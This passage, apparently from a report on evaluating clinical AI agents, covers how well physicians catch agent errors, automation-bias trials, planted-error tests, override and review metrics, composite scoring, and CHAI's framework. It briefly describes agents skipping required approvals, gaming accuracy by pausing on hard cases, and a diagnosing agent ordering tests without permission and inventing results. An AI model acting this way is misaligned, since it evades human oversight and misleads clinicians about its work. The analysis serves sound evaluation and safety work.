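remaining errors = W − dP + sQ,

where W is the number of wrong drafts, P is the number of wrong drafts that paused, Q is the number of right drafts that paused, d is the share of errors that reviewers catch and s is the share of right drafts that they spoil. With 70% detection, this gives 200 − 84 + 9 = 125.

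Even if reviewers caught every error in the drafts they saw and introduced none, 80 errors would remain in drafts the agent never showed them. If the agent paused on all 1,000 orders and reviewers performed as before, 100 errors would remain, 60 that they missed and 40 that they introduced. But they would have more than three times as many drafts to read. If the extra work cut detection to 40%, 160 errors would remain, more than when the agent paused on only 300 drafts.

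The formula assumes that reviewers replace each error they catch with the right decision. If one in ten of their corrections were wrong, about eight more errors would remain. Sending the correction back to the agent adds another risk. Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that agents often made new unsafe decisions after a correction.

A single success rate for reviewers, like the 90% in *READY or Not*, can hide poor detection. In the example with 70% detection, reviewers reach the right outcome on 255 of the 300 paused drafts, or 85%. A reviewer who signed everything unread would reach 60%, because 180 of the drafts were already right. If only one in ten paused drafts were wrong, the same reviewer would reach 90% without catching any errors. Evaluators should therefore measure detection and wrongful changes separately.

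### How to run the test

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, evaluators need drafts they already know are wrong. They can plant an error in a correct draft, for example by changing the potassium dose to 40 millimoles and citing the filtration rate of 62 from two days earlier. Wrong drafts from the agent's own test runs are better if there are enough of them, because planted errors may be easier to spot than the agent's own.

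Each case should have two versions, one with a correct draft from the agent and one with a wrong draft. Half the reviewers should see one version and half the other, so that a difficult case isn't mistaken for a failure of review. A third group of clinicians should decide the same cases without a draft. If this group usually chooses the correct 20 millimoles but reviewers who see the wrong draft usually approve 40, the draft misled them. If both groups choose 40, the problem is probably the case or the clinicians' knowledge of the protocol.

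Reviewers can know that some drafts contain errors, but not which ones or how many. The clinicians who score the reviewers' decisions shouldn't know which version each reviewer saw. The test should run on a copy of the record system, so that a planted order can't reach a patient.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Wrong drafts that the reviewer rejected or changed ÷ all wrong drafts reviewed |
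| Correction rate | Wrong drafts that ended with the right decision ÷ all wrong drafts reviewed |
| Wrongful-change rate | Right drafts that ended with a wrong decision ÷ all right drafts reviewed |
| Time per review | Median time from opening the request to deciding, separately for right and wrong drafts |
| Workload | Reviews per shift × average time per review, plus time spent on follow-up |

If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 60% to 78%. The uncertainty is larger if a few careless reviewers account for most of the misses, so testing 20 reviewers on five errors each is more informative than testing two reviewers on 50 each.

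The test should also match working conditions. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that nominal human oversight is insufficient when clinicians can't reliably detect errors, lack time to question outputs or face too many of them. At three minutes each, the 300 reviews in the example take 15 hours, and 1,000 would take 50. A reviewer who catches most errors in ten drafts in a quiet room may catch a much smaller share in 40 drafts on a busy ward, so evaluators should measure detection at the volume the hospital expects. The share of wrong drafts should also be realistic, because reviewers who keep finding errors will probably look harder for more.

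### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) gives the protocol for a randomised trial of this bias in physicians using a language model. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians could see unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

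In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

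These averages probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. Half of the cases in the flawed group came with sound advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model.

But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without AI. It therefore can't separate automation bias from the loss of the model's help on three cases, which may explain some of the gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

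*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
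|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The worked example's assumption of 40% detection is therefore not especially pessimistic. If reviewers caught only 20% of the wrong drafts, 185 orders would be wrong after review, compared with 200 before it. But the review of medical education cautions that the percentages don't transfer directly to hospital work, because the system was simulated. Rating a mammogram also depends on visual judgement, whereas a physician can check a potassium dose against a number and a written rule. The same review reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, so detection may be better for potassium orders.

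*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports contrary evidence from a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in routine care. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from the notes of those who didn't. Comparisons of history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment also showed no significant differences. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's content.

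The similarity of the notes is weaker evidence that physicians would catch an error. Nobody planted wrong advice, so physicians who agreed with PreA may have been right to do so. The notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot, and then they would not have been checking its output.

### Whether training or a better interface helps

Every physician in the Pakistani trial had received 20 hours of AI training, so that much training does not prevent the problem. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that physicians benefit more from language models when they get AI training. But a physician can get better at using good advice without getting better at rejecting bad advice.

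The evidence for changing what the reviewer sees is more direct. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. They evaluated six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour cue. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

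The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The colour cue also depends on other models detecting the error. In the suspected-peritonitis case described earlier, 13 of 16 systems gave a definite answer without the decisive test. A panel of such systems might well have shown a reassuring colour, and a reviewer who trusted it would have had even less reason to look further. A hospital that tries the colour cue should separately measure how often reviewers catch the errors it misses.

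Asking the agent to explain its recommendations is a less promising remedy. According to the review of medical education, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A potassium request that shows the filtration rate and the time of the blood test gives the physician specific facts to check, but a fluent paragraph about kidney function may not.

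### The Stanford pilot of hospital summaries

The controlled studies mostly use written cases, and clinicians may behave differently with their own patients. In 2025, Stanford Health Care piloted MedAgentBrief, an agent that drafts the account of a patient's hospital stay for the discharge summary. The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. A physician usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to write a discharge summary (Stanford University, 2026).

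TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week trial in which eleven hospital physicians had access to an agent that drafts discharge summaries. The agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted each summary from the patient's admission history and latest note, then revised it against the other notes in date order and added citations. Physicians received a new draft by secure email each night and could use it or ignore it. The agent wrote 1,274 daily summaries covering 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 57% of those discharges.

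Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries. They rated 88% of the unedited drafts as having no potential for harm. They found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations (invented content) in 2%. They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided that it posed no risk. With only 100 ratings, the true rate of summaries rated this way could be as high as about 5%.

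The study describes the omissions as "identifiable during physician review". That is true of every omission in the results, because physicians had to notice an omission to report it. The pilot included no planted errors, so it can't show how many omissions they missed or provide a detection rate. It does provide useful evidence about the faults that practising physicians notice in real drafts.

The 57% is also hard to interpret. A physician may have left out a draft because it was wrong, because she had already written her own or because she hadn't opened the email. Using a draft doesn't show that she checked it, either.

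The time measurements are a reason not to rely on reviewers' impressions. More than 65% of the physicians thought the tool saved time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved more than 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. Checking and revising a draft apparently took almost as long as writing a summary from scratch.

Physicians' average work exhaustion score fell from 1.75 to 1.20, which the researchers attribute to lower mental effort. However, exhaustion rose for two of the ten physicians who answered the survey, and mental workload rose for three. The pilot had no comparison group, so other changes during those ten weeks could explain part of the improvement.

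### What overrides, acceptance and review times can show

Once an agent is in use, a hospital can easily count how often reviewers change its drafts. This override rate depends on both the agent's errors and the reviewers' attention. In the worked example, reviewers who catch 70% of the errors change 93 of the 300 paused drafts (31%). If they catch only 40%, they change 57 (19%). Another 36 errors then get through, but a manager who sees only the lower override rate might conclude that the agent has improved.

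A real improvement could produce the same figure. Reviewers who catch 70% of errors would also change about 57 drafts if only 65 of the 300 were wrong. The override rate is the same in both situations, but planted errors can distinguish them because they measure detection directly.

Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, also note that few edits may mean that a draft is accurate or that nobody examined it closely. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, for example, physicians revised accounts of 100 hospital admissions towards a set quality standard, editing 31.5% of the text written by a language model and 44.8% of the text written by physicians. The model's versions were comparable or better in completeness and concision but contained more invented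 statements, which a hospital would have missed if it judged safety by the amount of editing.

Reviewers can also be wrong when they override an agent. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models and human staff extracted hospital quality measures from charts. When the two disagreed, the AI was correct nearly half the time. Independent clinicians should therefore judge a sample of the overridden cases before anyone counts the overrides as agent errors. Edits can still show developers recurring problems to fix, such as a missing detail that physicians keep adding.

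Review times are most informative when they are very short. A physician who approves an order two seconds after opening it can't have compared the dose with two blood results and the protocol. Four minutes is weaker evidence of a careful review, because she may have been answering the phone. The log can help if it also records whether she opened the kidney result, though opening a result doesn't prove she considered it.

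### Finding the errors that reviewers never saw

None of these measures covers the 80 wrong orders on which the agent never paused. To estimate how many there are, a hospital has to have clinicians check a random sample of the 700 unpaused orders. In a sample of 100, they would expect to find about 11 errors, which gives an estimate of about 80 among the 700, with a margin of error of roughly 40 either way. A sample of 300 would cut that margin to about 20.

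If a random sample of 100 orders contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 21 of the 700 orders.

The auditors are subject to automation bias too. If they catch only 70% of the errors in the sample, the hospital will estimate 56 errors instead of 80. The auditors should decide each case from the chart before seeing the agent's order. Some of the sample should also come from paused orders that reviewers approved, which contain another 36 errors in the worked example.

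Random sampling is inefficient when errors are rare. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a technical paper about the Stanford tool, proposes a jury of language models for continuous fact-checking of summaries. A hospital could use a similar jury to choose extra cases for clinicians to check, then correct the overall rate with the weighting method described earlier. Clinicians would still need to check some random cases that the jury passed, or errors the models share would go undetected.

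Poursoltan and colleagues recommend asking whether oversight after an action finds errors while someone can still correct them. An audit on the afternoon of a potassium order might lead to an earlier blood test for that patient, while a monthly audit can help only later patients.

Poursoltan and colleagues also describe silent deployment, in which the system runs on current cases while its outputs stay hidden from staff. A hospital could use this before launch to estimate how many drafts are wrong, and how many of the wrong drafts and of the right ones would trigger a pause. With these estimates, and the detection and wrongful-change rates from a test with planted errors, the hospital could fill in the formula with local figures. Sampling after launch can show whether the forecast was right.

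### Whether oversight continues after launch

Published studies rarely describe this kind of continuing check. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight ends as soon as the software goes live.

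The finding he reports doesn't support that conclusion. His article doesn't name the review or give its definition of a formal mechanism. A study can also omit a mechanism that the hospital has. For example, a paper about a model's first months might not describe the committee that later took over. Twelve studies are also too few to represent hospitals in general.

Larger reviews are more measured. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, concludes that governance after deployment exists but is incompletely specified in the literature, with little mature evidence from systems in routine use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of 22 studies, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI and 51.4% had no protocol for assessing bias. By those figures, about half of hospitals did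 some checking, but assessing accuracy is not the same as having a clinician regularly review cases.

There is even less evidence on agents. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) lists 29 agents and grades the evidence for each. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine had only early observational or simulated evidence, and none had reached the grade for prospective studies of clinical impact. Xu and colleagues also warn that an agent's errors can build on one another before a human intervenes. A reviewer who sees only the final order may then have to find a mistake made several steps earlier, so tests should plant errors in the evidence the agent gathered as well as in the dose it proposed.

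## Reporting the three results side by side

A hospital choosing an agent needs to see how the evaluators calculated each result. "Review: 73%", for example, could be either review precision or review recall.

### A table for reporting results

The table below shows results for an invented agent, Agent A, which drafts medication orders. The evaluators ran it once on each of 400 cases, 100 of which needed a physician's approval.

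| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Result (95% interval) | Excluded runs | Judge | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | 320 drafts that match the reference | 400 runs | 80.0% (75.8–83.6%) | None | Program compares drug, dose and timing | A 2.1 |
| Complete records | 380 records with every critical field | 400 runs | 95.0% (92.4–96.7%) | None | Program compares the log with the record server's list | A 2.1 |
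| Review recall | 40 needed pauses made | 100 runs that needed a pause | 40.0% (30.9–49.8%) | None | Program checks the trace | A 2.1 |
| Review precision | 40 needed pauses made | 55 pauses | 72.7% (59.8–82.7%) | None | Program checks the trace | A 2.1 |

The evaluators score the draft decision in every case, including those where the agent paused. If they scored only the orders that went ahead without a pause, an agent could raise its accuracy score by pausing on difficult cases.

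Evaluators should exclude a run only if the test itself failed, for example because the simulated record server crashed. If the agent crashes, the run counts as a failure. Reruns belong in the same column. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes Harness Lab, software for auditing general tests of tool-using models, which can rerun failed cases and recalculate the score. Rerunning is useful after a network fault, but if evaluators reran every failed case once, an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would score about 96%.

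The intervals show the uncertainty from testing a limited number of cases once each. Running each case three times would give 1,200 runs but still only 400 different cases, so evaluators should calculate the interval from the average for each case. Repeated runs are still worthwhile. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, a list of metrics from the Coalition for Health AI, cites a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus in which an agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used.

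The judge column should name the program, model or group of people that assigned the scores. When clinicians overrule an automatic judge, the hospital should keep both verdicts, as Harness Lab does.

The version label should refer to a full description of the model, harness, prompts, tools and hospital protocol. Evaluators should also record the version of the test, because AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that small changes in testing method had large effects on results in earlier exercises.

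### Two agents on the same cases

Suppose the evaluators run a second invented agent, Agent B, on the same 400 cases.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct draft decisions, out of 400 | 320 (80%) | 296 (74%) |
| Complete records, out of 400 | 380 (95%) | 280 (70%) |
| Needed pauses made, out of 100 | 40 (40%) | 85 (85%) |
| Needless pauses, out of 300 | 15 (5%) | 60 (20%) |
| Cases with the pause handled correctly, out of 400 | 325 (81.25%) | 325 (81.25%) |

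Agent A decided correctly whether to pause in 325 cases, pausing in 40 that needed it and going ahead in 285 that didn't. Agent B also got 325 right, with 85 correct pauses and 240 correct decisions to go ahead. Both score 81.25%, but Agent A's errors were mostly skipped approvals (60 missed pauses and 15 needless ones), while Agent B's were mostly needless pauses that wasted physicians' time (60, with 15 missed).

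A composite score combines several measurements into one number. Averaging accuracy, completeness and review recall equally gives Agent B 76.3 and Agent A 71.7. With weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.4 for completeness and 0.1 for recall, the same results put Agent A ahead, 82.0 to 73.5. If accuracy and completeness have equal weights, Agent B scores higher whenever recall has more than about 26% of the total weight.

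Averaging the scores with equal weights counts one needed pause as much as four correct decisions. One percentage point of recall is one case out of 100, while one percentage point of accuracy is four cases out of 400.

The choice of review measure can also change which agent ranks first. If the evaluators replace recall with F1, which combines precision and recall, Agent A leads on the equal average by 75.5 to 71.1.

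Even the six-point gap in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases both agents got wrong. If Agent B also got all 80 of Agent A's wrong cases wrong, a paired test would show a clear lead for Agent A. If the two agents never made an error on the same case, Agent A would be right in 104 cases that Agent B got wrong, and Agent B would be right in 80 that Agent A got wrong, a difference that chance could plausibly explain.

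### Counting the results together

A hospital may also want to know how often an agent gets everything right, but the three separate rates give only a range. Agent A made 80 wrong decisions, left 20 incomplete records and handled 75 pauses incorrectly. If each failure occurred in a different case, 175 cases would contain a failure and 225 (56.25%) would pass on all three. If every incomplete record and pause error occurred among the 80 cases with wrong decisions, 320 cases (80%) would pass.

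The separate rates leave similarly wide ranges for other questions.

| Number of cases | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passing all three | 225 to 320 | 101 to 280 |
| Wrong draft and a missed needed pause | 0 to 60 | 0 to 15 |
| Wrong draft with no pause at all | 25 to 80 | 0 to 104 |

Agent A has higher accuracy and completeness than Agent B and the same rate of correct pause handling, but Agent B could still pass all three checks in more cases. Multiplying Agent A's three rates gives 61.75%, but this equals the share of cases that pass all three only if the failures are independent, which is unlikely.

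The evaluators should therefore save the three results for each case together and add a fifth row to the reporting table for cases that pass all three. They should also publish the counts for all eight combinations of pass and fail, with missed and needless pauses listed separately. A hospital can use these counts to see how many wrong orders no reviewer would see. It can't calculate the counts later if the evaluators kept only the totals.

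### Policy-as-Skill: 286 ways to choose a winner

A study from outside medicine shows how much a composite ranking can depend on its weights. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, September 2026) compared 13 methods for applying an organisation's policies, such as its rules on data protection or the use of AI at work.

The paper's own approach packages each policy as a "skill", a software module with a version number. The skill defines which documents to search, what evidence a decision needs, when a person must review it and what the record must contain. Four of the 13 methods use skills. One of these only retrieves the relevant policies. The other three add an audit layer that checks citations and writes the record, a controller that can overrule the model with fixed rules, or both. The remaining nine methods include keyword search and language models with and without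 retrieved policies.

The team ran every method on 600 tasks, with 150 each on answering policy questions, checking compliance, classifying risk and detecting conflicts between policies. According to the reference labels, 453 of the tasks needed human review. The table shows seven of the methods.

| Method | Decision accuracy | Review F1 | Audit completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 33.5% | 0.425 | 62.5% |
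| Keyword search | 28.5% | 0.689 | 81.2% |
| Language model with retrieval | 49.8% | 0.695 | 81.2% |
| Skills, retrieval only | 53.3% | 0.855 | 87.4% |
| Skills with audit layer | 53.8% | 0.854 | 100% |
| Skills with controller | 61.2% | 0.820 | 87.5% |
| Skills with both | 61.2% | 0.820 | 100% |

The separate scores show what each part does. Adding the audit layer raised audit completeness from 87.4% to 100% and left the other two scores almost unchanged. Adding the controller raised accuracy but lowered the review score.

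The gain in accuracy also varied widely by task. Adding the controller to the version with an audit layer changed 401 of the 600 decisions. It corrected 181 wrong decisions, made 137 correct ones wrong, and changed the other 83 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy rose by 59.3 percentage points on conflict detection, where the reference decision was "needs review" in all 150 tasks, but fell by 23.3 points on risk classification. Without the conflict tasks, the version with both parts was 48.2% accurate, compared with 58.2% for the version with only the audit layer.

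Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Since 453 of the 600 tasks needed review, a system that sent every task to a person would have a review F1 of 0.860, slightly above the best of the 13 methods. And 100% audit completeness means that the audit layer produced all the fields its designers built it to produce, but doesn't show that the fields were correct.

The team also calculated a composite score from four components: decision, evidence, governance and the answer's similarity to the reference. It varied the four weights in steps of 0.1, which gives 286 combinations that add up to 1. The version with both parts ranked first in 35.1% of them, keyword search in 33.9%, and the version with only the audit layer in 30.8%. Keyword search was the least accurate of the 13 methods, but it scored very highly on the automatic evidence check because it copies text from the policies.

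The 286 combinations include 66 that give the decision a weight of zero, which few hospitals would choose, so these percentages don't show how likely each method is to rank first under sensible weights. Still, under the original weights, the version with both parts led the version with the audit layer by only 0.714 to 0.707, so a modest change in the weights could reverse their order. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that organisations should report a small set of measures and define acceptable trade-offs for each use.

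The study is good evidence about composite scores but weak evidence about how the methods would perform in a hospital. The 11 policy documents were short texts that the team wrote or adapted for research, and one expert set the reference labels. Every method that used a language model used the same small one, Gemma 4 E2B. The team had also studied errors on these 600 tasks while developing the controller, so the tasks were not a fresh test of it. These limitations don't affect the arithmetic of the 286 weightings, which would be equally valid for invented scores.

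### Better components, worse diagnoses

Separate scores can also mislead a hospital that tries to assemble a system from the best-scoring parts. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, using the same 2,400 abdominal cases as Hager and colleagues. They divided diagnosis into gathering information, interpreting laboratory results and naming the disease, then compared single models that did all three tasks with systems that gave each task to a separate agent.

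The team set aside 20 cases for development and split the rest into two halves of 1,190. On the first half, it tested eight models and picked the best for each job. GPT-4o gathered information most efficiently, GPT-4.1 interpreted laboratory results most accurately, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest diagnostic accuracy. The team combined these three models into a "Best of Breed" system and tested it on the second half.

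| System | Correct diagnoses | Cases with invented test results |
|---|---|---|
| Best of Breed | 67.7% | 165 (13.9%) |
| Top multi-agent system | 77.4% | 5 (0.4%) |

The best single model also did better than Best of Breed, getting 75.6% correct. The top multi-agent system used two of the same models in different roles. Gemini gathered and interpreted the information, and GPT-4o made the diagnosis.

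The handover between agents explains many of the failures. In 84 cases, the agent gathering information for Best of Breed stopped before it had essential results, particularly scans for patients with pancreatitis. The diagnosing agent had no permission to order tests but tried to in 165 cases, and the system invented results equally often.

The comparison with the top system probably overstates the gap, because the team used the same cases to pick the best of 25 alternatives and to measure the difference. But Best of Breed also had lower diagnostic accuracy than 23 of those 25 systems, so its poor result doesn't depend on that one comparison.

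The component measures may be part of the problem. The team chose the information gatherer by dividing its coverage of recommended tests by the number of tests it ordered. This favours an agent that orders few tests, which may be why the chosen one stopped too early. Across all the systems, this ratio had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06). Gemini and GPT-4o also had similar diagnostic accuracy on the first half (78.0% and 76.5%). Each model had gathered its own evidence, so Gemini's score didn't measure how well it would work with another model's evidence.

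This was one assembled system, built from models that are now obsolete and tested on four diseases at one hospital. The result shows that better components don't reliably make a better system, but it doesn't show how often they make a worse one. The team recommends testing the complete system before deployment. A hospital that combines one company's model with another's logging software and a third company's review rule has a new system, so all the scores in its reporting table need to come from tests of that system rather than from the best score for each component.

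### The case for a single number

A committee choosing among ten bids may not have an obvious winner if each bid has three scores. A single score per bid gives the committee a ranking that everyone can read, and makes it easy to track one product over several versions.

Choosing between Agent A and Agent B always involves a trade-off, even if nobody writes it down. Published weights let physicians, patients and bidders see that trade-off and object to it, which is a better argument for using them than convenience. A committee that only discusses the three scores may give the most weight to whichever one its most persuasive member cares about.

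Published weights are better than hidden ones. The committee should set the weights before it sees the results, because otherwise it could choose weights that favour a preferred bidder. It should also report how much the weights can change before a different bidder wins.

But a weighted average lets a strong score compensate for a dangerous one. Under the second set of weights, Agent A scores 82.0 even though it skipped 60% of required approvals. Raising its completeness from 95% to 100% would add two points to its composite score, as much as making 20 more of the needed pauses. Few physicians would accept that tradeoff, and someone who sees only the composite score wouldn't know it was built into the formula.

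The share of cases that pass all three requirements is a good summary because it uses no weights and is easy to understand, but it counts a missing timestamp and a skipped approval as equally bad. Defect-free accuracy has a similar weakness, since it treats every prohibited shortcut alike. The hospital still needs the separate results to find out what went wrong.

### Setting minimums before comparing agents

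A safer approach is to set a minimum for each dimension and compare only the agents that meet all of them. Suppose a hospital requires 70% accuracy, 90% complete records and 80% review recall. Agent A fails on recall and Agent B fails on completeness, so the hospital buys neither, even though a composite score would have ranked one above the other.

The separate results also show what each developer needs to fix. Agent A's developer could make the harness hold every order that requires approval, and Agent B's developer could repair the logging. After either fix, the evaluators need to repeat all the tests, because it may affect something else. For example, the new hold could also stop some orders that need no approval.

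The hospital has to decide whether an agent's measured score or the lower end of its 95% interval must meet the minimum. Agent B's recall was 85%, but the lower end of its interval was 76.7%, so it would fail a minimum of 80% if the lower end must meet it. Under this stricter rule, an agent tested on 100 cases that need review would have to pause correctly in at least 88 to pass. The rule, which *READY or Not* also uses, protects the hospital from accepting an agent that scored well by luck, but it will also reject some good agents when the test is small.

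Minimums are judgements too, and they create sharp boundaries. If the minimum recall is 80%, an agent with 79% fails, although patients would hardly notice the difference. If the hospital sets the minimums after testing, it can favour a bidder just as easily as with weights. The advantage of minimums is that clinicians can debate a rule such as "the agent may miss no more than one in five required approvals" much more easily than whether recall deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.4.

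Once several agents have passed, the hospital can compare them on the outcomes that matter most to it. If one agent is better on every measure, the hospital doesn't need to weight the measures. Otherwise, it might compare the errors that remain after human review and the reviewers' time. At three minutes per review, reviewing Agent A's 55 pauses would take 2.75 hours, and reviewing Agent B's 145 would take 7.25 hours.

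### The Coalition for Health AI's framework

Hospitals that want a ready-made set of measures may turn to the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership group of health systems and technology companies. CHAI (2026) released the first version of its testing framework for healthcare agents on 29 July, together with a guide to good practice. CHAI acknowledges that no accepted gold standard exists for evaluating agents.

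CHAI's work is voluntary, so a hospital that follows its framework is adopting advice rather than meeting a legal standard. *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Jim O'Neill, as deputy secretary of the US health department, said the department did not support CHAI and stressed that CHAI had no regulatory authority.

The framework lists dozens of measures, each with a definition and an intended use, and gives published results for many of them. It presents these results as reference points and calls for hospitals to set their own thresholds. Some of its measures closely match those in the reporting table. Its trace coverage rate is the share of sessions with a complete trace from start to finish. Completion under policies counts a task as successful only if the outcome is correct and the agent broke no rules, so it is a joint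 pass rate for decisions and conduct.

The Autonomy Index combines correctness and independence in a different way. AlShikh, Sayed Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, a white paper from the AI company Writer, originally defined it as

Autonomy Index = 1 − (human interventions ÷ total steps).

If people intervene in 5 of 50 steps, the index is 0.9. It doesn't measure correctness, so an agent that gets every step wrong without help scores the maximum of 1. The score also depends on how evaluators divide the work. One intervention gives 0.9 if they divide a task into 10 steps and 0.98 if they divide it into 50. The white paper reports tests of its measures on 3,000 simulated task outcomes, so its results don't show how independent real agents are.

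CHAI redefined the index as the share of predefined steps that the agent completes correctly, without direct human intervention, and within its permissions and oversight rules. CHAI's *Agentic AI* recommends checking the steps against expert review or several acceptable plans instead of a single correct path.

Adding correctness is a clear improvement, but two very different agents can still have the same score. Suppose one agent completes eight of a task's ten steps correctly and gets two wrong without asking anyone. Another completes eight correctly and passes the other two to a physician, as the protocol requires. Both score 0.8. CHAI asks evaluators to report unsafe, incorrect and rule-breaking steps separately, and a hospital would need those figures to tell the two agents apart.

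How evaluators treat required approvals can also decide the ranking. Suppose they treat each of the 400 cases in the earlier example as one step and count every correct draft made without a pause. Agent A paused 55 times, so at least 265 of its 320 correct drafts count. Agent B went ahead without a pause in 255 cases, so at most 255 of its drafts count. Agent A therefore ranks higher, even though it skipped 60 required approvals.

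CHAI's condition about oversight rules should disqualify those 60 cases, and either agent could then have the higher score. But 100 of the 400 cases require a physician's approval, so even a perfect agent could score at most 75%. Evaluators could leave these cases out of the denominator, but CHAI's definition doesn't specify whether they should. Anyone who reports the index needs to explain how they counted required approvals.

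*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a way to separate correctness from independence. Evaluators set the accuracy that an agent has to reach, run it without help, and then allow more and more human involvement until it reaches that level. Agents that meet the same minimum can then be compared by how much help they needed. Repeating the tasks at several levels of involvement can be expensive, and the help an agent needs to be accurate may be less than the review that hospital policy requires.

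CHAI's treatment of escalation is more useful for clinical work than its Autonomy Index. It separates reviews that a policy requires, appropriate requests prompted by danger or uncertainty, and rescues after the agent has failed. Only the rescues count against the agent. However, the escalation rate covers only cases that the agent handed over, so it misses those the agent should have handed over but didn't. CHAI's announcement warns that an agent might silently proceed when it should have paused. A hospital that uses the framework should therefore add review recall, the share of cases needing review that the agent handed over.

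The guide also requires agents that answer patients' phone calls to escalate any clinical warning sign unconditionally, and it exempts this rule from optimisation. Faster calls or happier patients can't make up for a missed escalation.

CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework* maps the measures against six types of agent activity and six areas of risk, and acknowledges 32 gaps. It lists no measures specific to how agents access and interpret healthcare data, or to how they structure information for people and other agents. A physician who has to approve an order depends on both. CHAI's interactive version covers ten areas of risk, including one for autonomy and delegated authority.

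The evidence behind the listed measures also varies. CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* says the group kept sources that involved no clinical deployment if they offered useful insight into safety or governance. Some measures come from software engineering, finance or construction, and CHAI notes it couldn't verify the source for a few of them. A hospital can use the framework as a checklist of things to measure, but it should test each measure on its own cases before making that measure a condition of purchase.
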